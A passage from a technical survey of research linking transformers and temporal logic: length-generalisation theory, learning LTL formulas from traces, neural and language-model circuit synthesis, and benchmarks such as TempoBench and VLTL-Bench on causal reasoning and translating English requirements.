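Researchers also use C-RASP to predict length generalisation. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 proof by Huang and colleagues that an idealised learner generalises to all lengths on exactly the languages that C-RASP can define. The proof does not establish how long the training strings must be.

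The 2026 paper examines how long the training strings must be when the learner is given every string up to some length, with the correct answers, and an upper limit on the size of the target program. The strings must be long enough to distinguish any two different languages that programs within the limit can define. For C-RASP, no algorithm can compute a sufficient length, even for programs with only two levels of counting.

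The proof encodes equations as strings. For example, the string

xx zzyuuv zzyuuv zzyuuv

has two x's, three y's and six z's. C-RASP can use the u's and v's to check that every block of z's is as long as the block of x's. The number of z's is then the number of x's times the number of y's. With addition as well, a program can encode any polynomial equation and accept a string only if the equation has a solution in whole numbers. No algorithm can decide whether such a solution exists in general, so none can decide whether a C-RASP program accepts any string at all. A computable limit on the training length would make that decision possible.

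If the transformer also rounds inside attention, one can compute a sufficient length, but that length can be exponential in the size of the network. For example, a one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can recognise the language of strings with at least 2ᵖ a's, whose shortest string has 2ᵖ letters. These are worst-case results for whole classes of languages, so much shorter strings may be enough for a particular language.

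### Why the theorems disagree about brackets

Bracket languages with limited nesting depth are definable in C-RASP but not with the temporal operator P alone. The theorems about C-RASP and P both concern soft attention without positional encodings, but they make different assumptions about rounding, so they do not contradict each other.

The depth of nesting is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets. In a long string of the form ()()..., this difference never exceeds one, but both counts keep growing. A network that rounds inside attention can count only up to a fixed limit, so it eventually loses track of the difference. Yang and colleagues (2026) made this precise by removing subtraction from C-RASP. The restricted version defines the same languages as P alone, and it cannot express the program for bracket depth, which needs subtraction.

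The table compares the four exact results. None of these transformers has a positional encoding.

| Attention | Rounding | Matching logic | (ab)+ | Brackets two deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, ties go to the nearest position | Not needed, values are finite | Full LTL | Yes | Yes |
| Soft | Everywhere | P | No | No |
| Soft, with some one-position heads | Everywhere | P and Y | Yes | No |
| Soft | Everywhere except the sums inside attention | C-RASP | Yes | Yes |

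Real computers round everywhere, as the P-only theorem assumes, but the attention span in that theorem is very large in practice. It is roughly 1 divided by the smallest positive number the computer can represent, which is more than 10³⁷ positions for the 32-bit numbers in the 2025 experiment. Other rounding errors would blur large counts much sooner, but Li and Cotterell (2025) confirm that attention could cover every earlier position in their test strings without its weights vanishing.

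The P-only theorem therefore correctly predicts the bracket failures but does not explain them. Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that the transformers in such experiments are large and precise enough to represent a correct solution, and attribute the failures to training. It seems that transformers can compute bracket depth at these lengths but rarely learn to do so from short strings.

These failures are also evidence against using C-RASP alone to predict length generalisation in practice. The depth experiment gives more support for this use, but its longest test strings were less than twice as long as its training strings, while those in the bracket experiment were more than twelve times as long.

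### Positional encodings and written reasoning

Most transformers in use have positional encodings, whose effect is less clear. When Li and Cotterell (2026) added sinusoidal or rotary encodings to models with only global heads, neither made up for the missing local attention, and both often lowered accuracy. The results in the table do not apply directly to Hahn and colleagues' trace generator, which has positional encodings and an encoder without masking. They also do not guarantee that the formula matching a transformer is small, since it can be exponentially larger than the network.

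All the theorems above are about networks that answer right after reading the string or predict a single next symbol. The largest gap is that they don't cover models that write out their reasoning before answering, which can read back their intermediate steps and use them as memory. Yang and colleagues (2023) cite a proof by Pérez and colleagues that transformers can solve every problem solvable in polynomial time if they can take a polynomial number of steps before answering. That proof uses attention that averages over the highest-scoring positions.

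Writing out intermediate steps makes parity easier to compute. A model can go through the string and write "even" or "odd" after each letter, so that each new word depends only on the previous word and one letter. But the model still has to find the right letter every time, and each word it writes makes the text longer. This written reasoning is called a chain of thought, and Yang and colleagues (2026) give long chains as one reason models need to work reliably on long inputs. A model could therefore learn a correct step-by-step method on short problems and still make mistakes when the reasoning runs longer than any it saw in training.

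## Learning formulas from traces and circuits from formulas

A neural network can also output a formula or a system. In specification mining, it takes a set of traces and outputs a formula that describes them. In reactive synthesis, it takes a formula and outputs a system, usually a circuit, that satisfies the formula whatever the environment does. A program can check the output in both tasks, but passing the check establishes much more about a circuit than about a formula.

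### Many formulas fit the same traces

Engineers often have logs of what a system did but no written specification, and they use specification mining to recover one. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) defines the standard version of the problem as finding the smallest LTL formula that is true of every positive trace and false of every negative one.

Suppose there are three complete finite traces, where a dash means that nothing happens:

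| Trace | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | request | grant | – |
| Positive | – | request | grant |
| Negative | request | – | – |

The rule behind them could be G(request → F grant), which fits all three. So do these formulas:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F grant | A grant comes at some point |
| X(request ∨ grant) | Something happens at step 1 |
| G(request → X grant) | A grant comes directly after every request |
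| (request ∧ X grant) ∨ X request | The trace starts like one of the two positive traces |

The smallest formula is F grant, so it is the correct answer as the problem is defined. But it also accepts the trace "grant, request, nothing", in which the request is never granted. Adding this trace as a negative example rules out every formula in the table except G(request → X grant), and adding a positive trace with a grant two steps after the request rules out that one too. Even then, X F grant ("a grant comes after step 0") fits all five traces and is smaller than the intended rule.

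The preference for small formulas is meant to exclude long ones that merely describe the given traces. With only positive traces, however, the smallest fitting formula is the constant "true". One remedy that Neider and Roy describe is to set a size limit and look for a fitting formula such that no other fitting formula within the limit is stricter.

### A network that writes formulas

In *Learning to Estimate System Specifications in Linear Temporal Logic*, Işık, Gol and Cinbis trained networks on a version of the task with a single positive trace. They swapped the inputs and outputs of LTLRandom35, which are random formulas and symbolic traces, so that the network reads a trace and writes a formula. They compared an encoder-decoder transformer, a decoder-only transformer based on the language model Llama, and Mamba, a type of network that updates an internal state as it reads instead of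 using attention.

The formulas are in Polish notation, where a formula is malformed only if it stops before every operator has its arguments, like `Ua`, or continues after it is complete, like `Uabc`. The program therefore only has to control the end symbol, blocking it while an argument is missing and forcing it once the formula is complete. This turned 77% of the malformed outputs into correct formulas.

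The table gives averages over three training runs on 99,038 test traces.

| Network | Correct | Exact match | Malformed without syntax control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 94.38% | 1.00% | 5.37% |
| Mamba | 98.23% | 0.98% | 0.26% |
| Llama-based | 95.75% | 0.93% | 6.76% |

The best runs of the three types were almost equally good, so Mamba's lead mostly reflects more stable training.

Exact matches with the original formula would be rare for any network, because the trace does not determine the formula. For the trace b ∧ ¬d ; {b}, all nine trained networks gave an answer equivalent to ¬d ∧ G b. The original formula also mentioned a and c, but the trace contains no information about them. Işık, Gol and Cinbis nevertheless take the combination of high correctness and almost no exact matches as a sign that the networks learned what formulas mean.

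Since the constant "true" would always count as correct, the study also measures distinctiveness, the share of other traces that a formula rejects:

distinctiveness = 1 − (other traces that satisfy the formula) / (number of other traces)

A formula that holds on 50 of 1,000 other traces scores 0.95, and the formula "true" scores 0. In a test on 1,000 traces, Mamba's formulas had a mean score of 0.95 and a median of 0.99.

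Distinctiveness does not penalise copying the trace. For the trace true ; b ; d ∧ e ; c ; {true}, all nine networks produced X(b ∧ X(d ∧ e ∧ X c)), which restates the trace step by step. No correct formula can be stricter than such a transcription, so a program that only transcribed traces of this kind would always be correct and get the highest possible distinctiveness. An engineer wants a formula that also holds on the system's other runs, but neither correctness nor distinctiveness tests this.

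Some answers also contained unnecessary operators. For true ; ¬b ; {true}, one transformer answered ¬(X b ∧ X³⁰ a), with 30 X operators before the a, although ¬X b would have been enough.

Mamba produced a formula 8,327 times faster than a search through all formulas with up to four operators, and 264,019 times faster when the search also had to pick the most distinctive formula. Mamba's formulas averaged 17.7 operators, far more than this search could reach. However, the search was not a strong baseline, because it returned every fitting formula instead of one and used only simple rules to skip duplicates.

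### Faster search and richer formulas

*LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) presents Bolt, a much better search tool that learns formulas from positive and negative finite traces. Bolt lists formulas in order of size and stores each one's truth values on each trace as a string of bits, so evaluating X only requires shifting the bits by one place. If two formulas have the same truth values at every step of every trace, Bolt keeps only one.

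The number of formulas still grows exponentially, and this approach gets little further than size 8. If no formula has fitted by then, Bolt combines the ones it has using only "and" and "or". From then on, only a formula's truth value at the first step of each trace matters, so Bolt needs less memory and can discard more duplicates. In the request example, request ∧ X grant is true only of the first positive trace and X request only of the second, so joining them with "or" gives a formula that fits. Such combinations can memorise the traces, as this example shows.

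On a suite of over 15,000 tasks, Bolt was more than 100 times faster than earlier tools in 70% of cases, and its formulas were no larger than theirs in 98%. These results cannot be compared with Mamba's, because learning from two sets of finite traces is a different task from describing one infinite trace.

Other recent work extends what the formulas can express. *Mining Beyond the Bools* (2026) learns from traces whose variables can be of any data type, not only true or false. *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (2026) learns formulas with time limits by reducing the problem to mining formulas without them. Neural methods remain a small part of the field. Neider and Roy list two that use graph neural networks. Neither guarantees that its formula fits the traces, whereas most of the search methods do.

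### A circuit for two clients

An arbiter is a circuit that controls access to a shared resource. With two clients, its inputs are the requests r₁ and r₂, and its outputs are the grants g₁ and g₂. Its specification is

G ¬(g₁ ∧ g₂) ∧ G(r₁ → F g₁) ∧ G(r₂ → F g₂)

A solver looking for a satisfying trace can choose both the requests and the grants, but a circuit has to satisfy the formula for every possible sequence of requests, without knowing future requests. The simplest solution ignores the requests and gives each client access in turn.

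Suppose the specification instead required immediate grants, with G(r₁ → g₁) ∧ G(r₂ → g₂). It would still have satisfying traces, but no circuit could satisfy it, because both clients might make a request at the same step. Such a specification is unrealisable. A tool can prove this by giving a strategy for the environment, here "make both requests at step 0", and can write that strategy as a circuit too. Adding the assumption G ¬(r₁ ∧ r₂) makes the specification realisable again. In most specifications, as here, a list of assumptions about the environment implies a list of guarantees.

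Synthesis tools commonly write circuits in the AIGER format, which consists almost entirely of numbers. Each signal has an even number, and the odd number after it stands for its negation. The alternating arbiter takes six lines:

```
aag 3 2 1 2 0
2
4
6 7
6
7
```

The header lists three signals, two inputs, one latch, two outputs and no AND gates. The next two lines declare the requests as signals 2 and 4. The line `6 7` declares the latch, a one-bit memory. Its current value is signal 6 and its next value is signal 7, the negation of 6, so it flips at every step. The last two lines use signal 6 as the first grant and signal 7 as the second, so exactly one grant is true at any time. In circuits with AND gates, each gate has a line that gives the number of its output and then the numbers of its two inputs.

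### Neural synthesis from 2021 to 2024

Because AIGER is text, a transformer can learn to write it. *Neural Circuit Synthesis from Specification Patterns* (Schmitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) trained a transformer to translate specifications into circuits. For the two-client arbiter, the model produced a circuit that alternates as above.

They mainly lacked training data. The annual synthesis competition, SYNTCOMP, had only 346 suitable specifications, so they split these into 2,099 assumptions and guarantees and recombined them. Their program added guarantees until the specification became unrealisable, then assumptions until it was realisable again, and so on. The classical tool Strix generated the circuits. This produced 200,000 training pairs. Half had unrealisable specifications, for which the answer was a strategy for the environment.

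The transformer first processes each assumption and guarantee separately and then all of them together, which improved accuracy by about 10 percentage points. It proposes up to 16 circuits for each specification, and a model checker tests them, which is far easier than synthesis. With 16 attempts, at least one circuit was correct for 78.7% of new specifications, compared with 53.1% for a single attempt. The transformer also solved 31.1% of the specifications on which Strix had timed out after two minutes.

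The transformer solved 67.6% of the 145 SYNTCOMP benchmarks that were small enough for it to attempt, out of 346 in total. The training patterns came from SYNTCOMP, so the parts of each benchmark were familiar even if the combinations were new. A set of smart home specifications that supplied no patterns is a better test of generalisation. The transformer solved 47.6% of those within its size limits and 11.1% of the whole set. Over five training runs, Schmitt and colleagues reported that it solved an average of 40.0% of the specifications within the limits.

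Many of the wrong circuits were close to correct ones. In *Iterative Circuit Repair Against Formal Specifications*, Cosler, Schmitt and colleagues (2023) therefore trained a second transformer that reads a specification and a faulty circuit and writes a corrected one. If the result is still wrong, the transformer tries to repair it again. About 39% of the training examples were faulty circuits from the first transformer, and they made the rest by deleting lines or changing numbers in correct circuits. When the solver's circuit was very different from the faulty one and they had found a correct circuit closer to it, they used the closer one as the target.

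For an arbiter with four clients, the first transformer produced a circuit that used the same signal for two grants, which violates mutual exclusion. The first repair improved the circuit's counter, but two grants still shared a signal. The second repair produced a correct arbiter that serves the four clients in turn.

| Test set | Before repair | After up to five repairs |
|---|---|---|
| New specifications | 77.1% | 83.9% |
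| Strix timed out | 26.1% | 34.2% |
| SYNTCOMP, within size limits | 64.1% | 75.9% |
| Smart home, within size limits | 42.9% | 66.7% |

The smart home percentages fit a set of only 21 specifications, so the large gain there amounts to five more circuits.

*NeuroSynt* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) runs a larger transformer alongside classical tools and accepts the transformer's circuit only if a model checker verifies it. The transformer alone solved 374 of the 1,075 SYNTCOMP 2022 benchmarks, or about 35%. Together with Strix, it solved 31 more benchmarks than Strix alone could in an hour.

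The transformer solved twenty benchmarks that no classical tool in the comparison had solved. Nearly all were variants of one arbiter specification that were unrealisable because they required two grants at the same step. The transformer had apparently learned to recognise this contradiction in specifications too large for the classical tools to solve, which is useful but narrow. A broader advantage was that its circuits had 54.9% fewer latches than Strix's on benchmarks that both solved.

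### Language models on the same benchmarks

General language models have since overtaken these specialised networks. The SYNTCOMP collection, which other tests such as TempoBench also draw on, had grown to 1,586 specifications by 2025. The classical tool ltlsynt won that year's competition, solving 1,297 specifications.

*Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) compared the classical tool ltlsynt with language models on the 433 specifications labelled as realisable. Given ten minutes per specification, ltlsynt produced 396 circuits. A model checker confirmed 354 of them and ran out of time on the rest. GPT-5 had one attempt at each specification, at medium reasoning effort. It solved 229 when it wrote in SMV, the input language of a model checker, but only 150 when it wrote in AIGER, where 145 of its answers contained syntax errors. Qwen, a much smaller open model, could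 keep trying for ten minutes but solved only 50 in SMV and 4 in AIGER. ltlsynt took 4.6 seconds per solution on average, compared with 107 for GPT-5 in SMV.

Two months later, *Natural Synthesis* (2026) reported the opposite ranking with newer models and a more favourable set-up. The models wrote Verilog, a hardware language that resembles ordinary program code, and used their highest reasoning setting. When a circuit was wrong, the model checker returned a counterexample and the model tried again. The table shows how many of the 1,586 specifications they solved.

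| Model | First attempt | After one counterexample | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,311 | 1,355 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,449 | 1,467 |

GPT-5.5 beat ltlsynt even without feedback. Its advantage over GPT-5 is smaller than it looks in *Natural Synthesis*, because the paper scores GPT-5's 229 solutions out of 1,586 specifications. Egolf and colleagues tried GPT-5 on only 433 specifications, and it solved 53% of them.

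The benchmarks are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training, although the study removed names and comments. Recall alone probably does not explain the scores, because GPT-5.5 solved only 123 specifications with its reasoning turned off. The study shows that language models can solve more of these problems than the best classical tools, but it does not compare compute use on equal terms, so it does not show that the models need less compute.

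### Matching circuits to formulas

A company with a library of tested circuits might prefer to reuse one instead of building another. Krsmanovic and colleagues trained a network to search such a library, using a method they call contrastive neural model checking. The network turns the formula and each circuit into lists of 1,024 numbers, and a circuit's list should be similar to the formula's if the circuit satisfies the formula.

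The network has two encoders, one for formulas and one for circuits, both based on CodeBERT, a model pre-trained on program code. The training data are 295,665 formulas, each with a circuit that Strix built for it. In a batch of 100 pairs, for example, the program compares every circuit with every formula, which gives 10,000 similarity scores. Training raises the 100 scores of the original pairs and lowers the other 9,900. This avoids model checking all those combinations, but some circuits happen to satisfy another pair's formula. Krsmanovic and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the supposed mismatches are actually matches.

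In their main test, the network ranked a set of circuits by similarity to a formula that only one of them satisfied.

| Circuits to choose from | Number of tests | Correct circuit in top 1% | In top 10% | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 27.3% | 57.6% | 17.2 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 40.0% | 85.0% | 98.6 |

A random order would give mean ranks of about 50 and 500. The better percentages for the larger sets may be due to chance, since there were only 20 tests. Some of what the network learned also carried over to longer specifications. After training only on formulas with one guarantee each, it placed the correct circuit at a mean rank of 254.9 out of 1,000 for formulas with several guarantees.

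Krsmanovic and colleagues then trained the encoders further to predict whether a circuit satisfies a formula. The F1 score rose from 0.839 with plain CodeBERT to 0.894 with the contrastive training. Neither a high similarity score nor a "yes" from this classifier proves that a circuit satisfies a formula, so the network is more useful for shortlisting circuits to model check. In the larger test, model checking the 100 highest-ranked circuits instead of all 1,000 would have found the right one in 17 of 20 cases.

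### What the checker certifies

When a model checker accepts a circuit, it has proved that the circuit satisfies its formula for every sequence of inputs, whether the circuit came from a classical solver, a small transformer or GPT-5.5. The proof covers only what the formula requires, so the alternating arbiter is provably correct even though it grants access to clients that never asked for it. If the specification contains assumptions, the guarantees hold only in environments that meet them.

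The proof applies to one fixed circuit. *Natural Synthesis* also asked language models for designs that work with any number of clients. No algorithm can verify such designs in general, so the study checked each one at several sizes, up to the largest in SYNTCOMP. A design that passes with 27 clients could therefore still fail with 28. When given counterexamples, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced designs that passed these checks for an average of 38.3 of 57 specifications.

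The checker confirms only that a learned formula fits the given traces. F grant and G(request → F grant) both fit the three traces above, but only F grant holds on the trace grant, request, nothing. Some search tools can also prove that no smaller formula fits, but in this example the smallest formula is not the intended one.

If engineers have a model of the system, they can model-check the learned formula against it. A positive result proves that the formula holds on every run of the model, including runs that nobody recorded. But this does not make the formula a requirement, because a formula learned from the traces of a faulty system may accurately describe the fault.

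## How language models reason about runs of a specified system

Users of a circuit known to be correct may still need to predict what it will do on certain inputs or explain why it produced a certain output. Researchers test language models on both tasks, using systems small enough for a program to compute the answers.

LTLBench (2024) was an early test of this general kind. Tang and Belle generated random graphs whose arrows show which event can follow which, and a random LTL formula for each graph. The model checker NuSMV determined whether the formula held on every run, and the language model got the same problem in English and had to answer "True" or "False" directly. Six models scored between 54% and 60% on 2,000 problems with three events and three operators, with GPT-3.5 Turbo at 56%. The correct answer was "True" for half the problems, so guessing would give 50%.

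Some of these errors may come from a flaw in the benchmark. In the published example, event 3 comes first, event 1 or 2 can follow it, and event 2 or 3 can follow event 1. The NuSMV code puts each option on its own line, but NuSMV uses only the first line that matches, so event 3 always leads to event 1, and event 1 always leads to event 2. "Event 2 happens eventually" is therefore true of the code but not of the English description, which lets events 3 and 1 alternate forever. If the other problems have the same flaw, the benchmark could mark correct answers wrong.

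### From a formula to a question about causes

Holzer, Fishell and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanics of Learned Reasoning 1*, introduced TempoBench, which asks about a single run of a system built from an LTL specification. They revised it heavily in 2026. The pipeline has three steps:

- The classical tool ltlsynt turns a SYNTCOMP specification into a Mealy machine.
- A second tool walks through the machine, choosing random legal transitions, and records the run.
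- A third tool, CORP, computes which inputs were necessary for an output.

The 2026 version uses seven specifications of arbiters, load balancers and the board game Chomp. Their machines have 7 to 69 states, and the runs last 3 to 15 steps.

A Mealy machine has finitely many states, and its current state and inputs together determine its output and next state. For example, a Mealy machine could manage code reviews, merging a change once a reviewer has approved it and its tests pass.

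| State | Condition on the inputs | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed | Approval | Wait | Approved |
| Unreviewed | No approval | Wait | Unreviewed |
| Approved | Tests pass | Merge | Unreviewed |
| Approved | Tests fail | Wait | Approved |

In one run, the reviewer approves at step 0 while the tests fail. At step 1 the tests pass, the reviewer does nothing, and the machine merges the change. The merge depended on the approval at step 0 and the passing tests at step 1. The failed tests at step 0 and the reviewer's inaction at step 1 were not necessary, because the machine would still have merged the change at step 1 if either had been different.

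The approval and the passing tests are the minimal cause of the merge. A set of inputs is a minimal cause of an output if the inputs and the output both occurred in the run, some change to those inputs would have prevented the output, and no smaller part of the set meets these two conditions. An answer listing all four inputs would include the cause but would not be minimal.

TempoBench has two tasks. In the simulation task, the model receives the full list of transitions and a run, and reports the input, output and next state at every step. The run already shows the inputs and outputs, so the model mainly has to find the matching transition and keep track of the state. In the cause task, the model gets the same machine and run and has to name the necessary inputs at each step, or answer "no constraints" if there are none.

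### Scores

Holzer and colleagues describe a test set of 1,500 samples, half of which have runs of more than six steps, although an appendix table lists 500 samples for several models. They tested six configurations of five models. A step counts as correct only if the whole answer for that step matches, and a response that the scoring program cannot parse gets zero for every step.

In the 2026 results, DeepSeek R1 scored 96.0% on simulation, and the lowest of the six configurations scored 75.3%. The scores for causes were much lower.

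| Configuration (2026 results) | Causes, all steps | Causes, only steps that have one | Copied the transition's full condition, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.2% | 32.8% | 49.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.0% | 24.6% | 93.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.3% | 21.0% | 60.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.7% | 24.4% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning | 79.2% | 24.8% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 69.8% | 32.1% | 23.3% |

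Scores in the first column are inflated for models that often answer "no constraints", because that answer is right at about 80% of the steps. A program that always gave it would beat both reasoning configurations. The second column leaves those steps out to remove this advantage.

In most errors on the full set of steps, models listed inputs that the reference answer left out. Such errors made up 94.9% of Sonnet 4.6's wrong steps, 99.8% of Haiku 4.5's and 84.4% of R1's. Models often copied the whole condition of the transition the machine had taken. Holzer and colleagues conclude that the models can look up what a system does but struggle to reason about what would have happened with other inputs.

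A step can have several equally valid minimal causes, but this barely affects the conclusion, because accepting all of them raises no score by more than 2.6 points. R1 scores 32.1% with this allowance and 29.8% without it. Unreadable answers do not explain the low scores of R1 or Sonnet 4.6 either, as about 97% of their answers were readable. They matter more for DeepSeek V3 and for V3.2 with reasoning, which gave readable answers 53.0% and 77.8% of the time. The 77.8% conflicts with V3.2's score of 79.2% in the table, since unreadable answers score zero. Another table in the paper gives 71.8% instead.

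The first version of TempoBench, from 2025, used different samples and scoring. It reported an average F1 score of 65.6% for identifying causes on normal problems and 7.5% on hard ones, which had more states, transitions and inputs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 56.7% to 3.6%, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 61.5% to 12.5%.

### What the prompt asks

A more serious objection is that the 2026 prompt defines a cause inconsistently. At first, causes are the inputs required for the transition, meaning both the output and the next state. In the final question, they are the inputs required to produce the same output at that step, whatever the next state.

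The two questions have different answers for one of the benchmark's arbiters. Its output depends only on its current state, and its two inputs, t₀ and t₁, affect only its next state. The table gives the answers to both questions for an eight-step run that Holzer and colleagues discuss in detail.

| Step | State before → after | Needed for the output and next state | Needed for the output | Reference answer |
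|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 → 2 | ¬t₀ and t₁ | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | 2 → 6 | t₀ | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2 | 6 → 4 | t₁ | Nothing | Nothing |
| 3 | 4 → 6 | t₀ | Nothing | Nothing |
| 4 | 6 → 4 | t₁ | Nothing | Nothing |
| 5 | 4 → 5 | ¬t₀ | Nothing | Nothing |
| 6 | 5 → 4 | t₁ | Nothing | t₁ |
| 7 | 4 → 5 | ¬t₀ | Nothing | Nothing |

The reference answer matches neither question. Holzer and colleagues explain that without t₁ at step 6, the machine would have gone to state 3 instead of state 4, changing the output at step 7. But t₁ has the same effect on the next output at steps 2 and 4, where the reference answer lists nothing.

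The reference answer does match a third question, about which inputs anywhere in the run were necessary for the output at the last step. At step 6 this arbiter is in state 5 or 6, whatever the earlier inputs were. From either state, t₁ leads to state 4 and ¬t₁ to state 3, so the output at step 7 depends only on t₁ at step 6. The 2025 version defined the task this way, as a search for all the earlier inputs behind one chosen output, but the 2026 prompt has a separate question for each step.

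If this run is typical, many of the answers counted as errors correctly answer some part of the prompt. Copying the transition's condition answers the first question, and "no constraints" answers the final one. In this arbiter, a model that answered the final question perfectly would score zero on the steps that have a cause, which are the steps used to calculate the 32.1%. R1 left out a necessary input, without adding a wrong one, at 38.8% of those steps, compared with 5.1% of all steps. That would be expected if R1 often answered the final question as written, but it could also have missed real causes.

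Read literally, the prompt's formal definition also makes no input necessary. Under the definition, an input is necessary only if no possible input produces the transition once the requirement for that input is dropped. But the input that actually occurred always remains possible and still produces the transition.

It is unclear how much of the overall gap these problems explain. In the other machines, the output may depend directly on the inputs, which would make the questions more similar. Holzer and colleagues could find out by rerunning the test with a prompt that names one output and asks for all the inputs that produce it.

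A case study by Holzer and colleagues shows how much wording can matter. When the problem was in formal notation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got all eight steps right except step 6. The researchers then rewrote the problem as a story about a failing reactor, with a description of every transition, and Sonnet got only three steps right. The story often described transitions with the same output differently, depending on the state the reactor reached. Sonnet's answers matched the third column of the table except at steps 5 and 7, where the story described both options in the same words. Holzer and colleagues accept that the five "errors" were correct answers to the question as worded in the story.

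### Hiding part of the machine

Another experiment tested whether the models used the transitions in the description by removing some of them. With only a quarter of the transitions visible, the simulation score of DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning fell from 66.9% to 28.8%. The model's score on steps with a cause barely changed, from 24.2% to 24.6%. Holzer and colleagues take this as evidence that the models never used the transitions to reason about alternatives.

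The score on all steps, however, fell from 71.8% to 46.4%, which suggests that the reasoning configuration did compare alternatives at many steps. To justify "no constraints", a model has to see that the other transitions from the same state give the same output, and hiding those transitions removes that evidence. Without reasoning, V3.2 copied the condition at about 95% of steps regardless of how much of the machine was visible, so the paper's explanation fits that configuration much better.

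### Fine-tuning on causes

Holzer and colleagues also trained three small models on 50,000 TempoBench samples each. Most of the training signal came from worked explanations, which go through the transitions one by one and describe what other inputs would have done. The test runs differed from the training runs but came from the same machines.

Llama-3.1-8B scored zero on steps with a cause before training and 15.6% after. The zero is weak evidence about its reasoning, because only 0.3% of the untrained model's answers were readable. Training on a mix of general instructions and code, with no TempoBench data, gave 15.4%. Combining TempoBench with general instructions gave 21.7%, which is better evidence that the benchmark's data help. But an appendix table lists different scores for the same three training sets, at 3.7%, 13.3% and 14.9%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the table lists 14.5% after TempoBench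 training and 10.5% after training on worked maths solutions.

The gains were smaller on a separate test set in which every step has a cause. The best 8B model scored 12.3%.

Training on TempoBench shows little sign of a general benefit. In one comparison, Llama-3.1-8B was trained on TempoBench alone, with explanations included, and stayed within 2.4 points of its original score on all eight standard benchmarks, with three small gains and five small losses. When the training used only final answers, without explanations, the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 22.1 points.

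Transfer to other tests of causal reasoning was uneven. CLadder consists of yes-or-no questions about short stories with given probabilities. On its questions about indirect effects, where one thing affects another through a third, Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.5% after training on TempoBench and general instructions, and 43.9% after training on general instructions alone. Over all question types, the model trained on TempoBench and general instructions scored 55.1%, and the one trained on maths and general instructions scored 55.5%. Each model had only one training run, and Holzer and colleagues advise treating differences of a few points as noise.

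### With and without tools

TempoBench tests what language models can work out in text, without running code. A short program could simulate the system by looking up each transition, and CORP already computes the causes, so a low score does not mean that an agent with code tools would fail at the same task. A low score is more relevant to cases where nobody has an exact description of the system, as in most investigations of real failures. Those cases are also harder than TempoBench, which gives the language model the complete machine.

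Zhou and colleagues (2026) also excluded solvers to measure deduction rather than tool use. On their hardest problems about time intervals, small and mid-sized models often fell into repetitive loops. More advanced models failed mainly because their reasoning, though valid, grew too long for the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. A solver would avoid this second kind of failure if the model translated the question correctly.

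As of December 2026, no TempoBench scores for the strongest models appear to be public. The nearest 2026 results on LTL tasks measure other skills. *Names Don't Matter* tests GPT-5.2 on finding a satisfying trace, and *Natural Synthesis* tests GPT-5.5 on building a circuit.

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) compares language models' reasoning with and without a formal tool. When models judged by themselves whether a recorded run obeyed a set of rules about time, their accuracy fell as the relevant events moved further apart and as the number of rules or propositions grew. In the other setup, models only labelled which propositions were true at each step, and an LTL algorithm handled the reasoning about time. Even small models used this way matched or beat frontier models that judged the whole run by themselves.

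## Translating English requirements into temporal logic

Most people state requirements in English, so a person or a language model has to translate them into temporal logic before a model checker or synthesis tool can use them. The tool can report success even when the formula differs from what people meant.

### One sentence, two formulas

English leaves open many details that LTL has to settle. *LTLGuard* gives the example "every request is followed by a grant", which could mean a grant at the same step, at the next step or at any later step. Other ambiguities concern which parts of a sentence belong together. Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, discuss an instruction that tells a robot to avoid region 5 until it reaches street 4 "while" making a delivery. With simplified propositions, the two readings are:

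(¬region5 U street4) ∧ F(pickup ∧ F dropoff)

¬region5 U (street4 ∧ F(pickup ∧ F dropoff))

The first formula lets the robot make the delivery at any time. The second requires a delivery after the robot reaches street 4. Suppose the robot picks up the package at step 0, drops it off at step 1, reaches street 4 at step 2 and then does nothing forever, without ever entering region 5. This trace satisfies the first formula and violates the second.

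Sundarsingh and colleagues chose the first reading as the reference answer for their dataset, so the second counts as an error. A solver can find a trace that satisfies one formula and violates the other, but only the person who gave the instruction can say which formula is right.

### From a sentence to propositions in the world

English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, divide the task into steps and provide reference answers for each. Their benchmark, VLTL-Bench, has three scenarios: a warehouse, search and rescue, and traffic lights. One warehouse sentence goes through these steps:

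| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Find the propositions | "drop off long chair to loading dock"; "wait"; "look for glass for alcoholic beverage" |
| Replace them with placeholders | At every moment, at least one of p₁, p₂ or p₃ holds |
| Translate the structure | G(p₁ ∨ p₂ ∨ p₃) |
| Ground the placeholders | G(deliver(bench, loading_dock) ∨ idle ∨ search(wine_glass)) |

The third step needs only logic, but the fourth, grounding, requires knowing that the "long chair" is listed as a bench in this warehouse's software. Grounding is much easier if the propositions are already recorded events, as with rules written directly over an AI agent's tool calls.

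The benchmark's sentences come from 43 templates, 36 of them taken from nl2spec, an interactive translation tool. Each sentence comes with two traces, one that satisfies the correct formula and one that violates it. A translation passes if it is true of the first trace and false of the second.

The table shows the best result in each scenario. English and colleagues tested the middle three rows with correct input from the earlier steps.

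| Task | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the propositions (overlap with the reference) | 94.4% | 96.6% | 93.1% |
| Translating the structure | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grounding one proposition | 82.3% | 69.5% | 34.4% |
| Grounding every proposition in a sentence | 68.6% | 51.4% | 13.0% |
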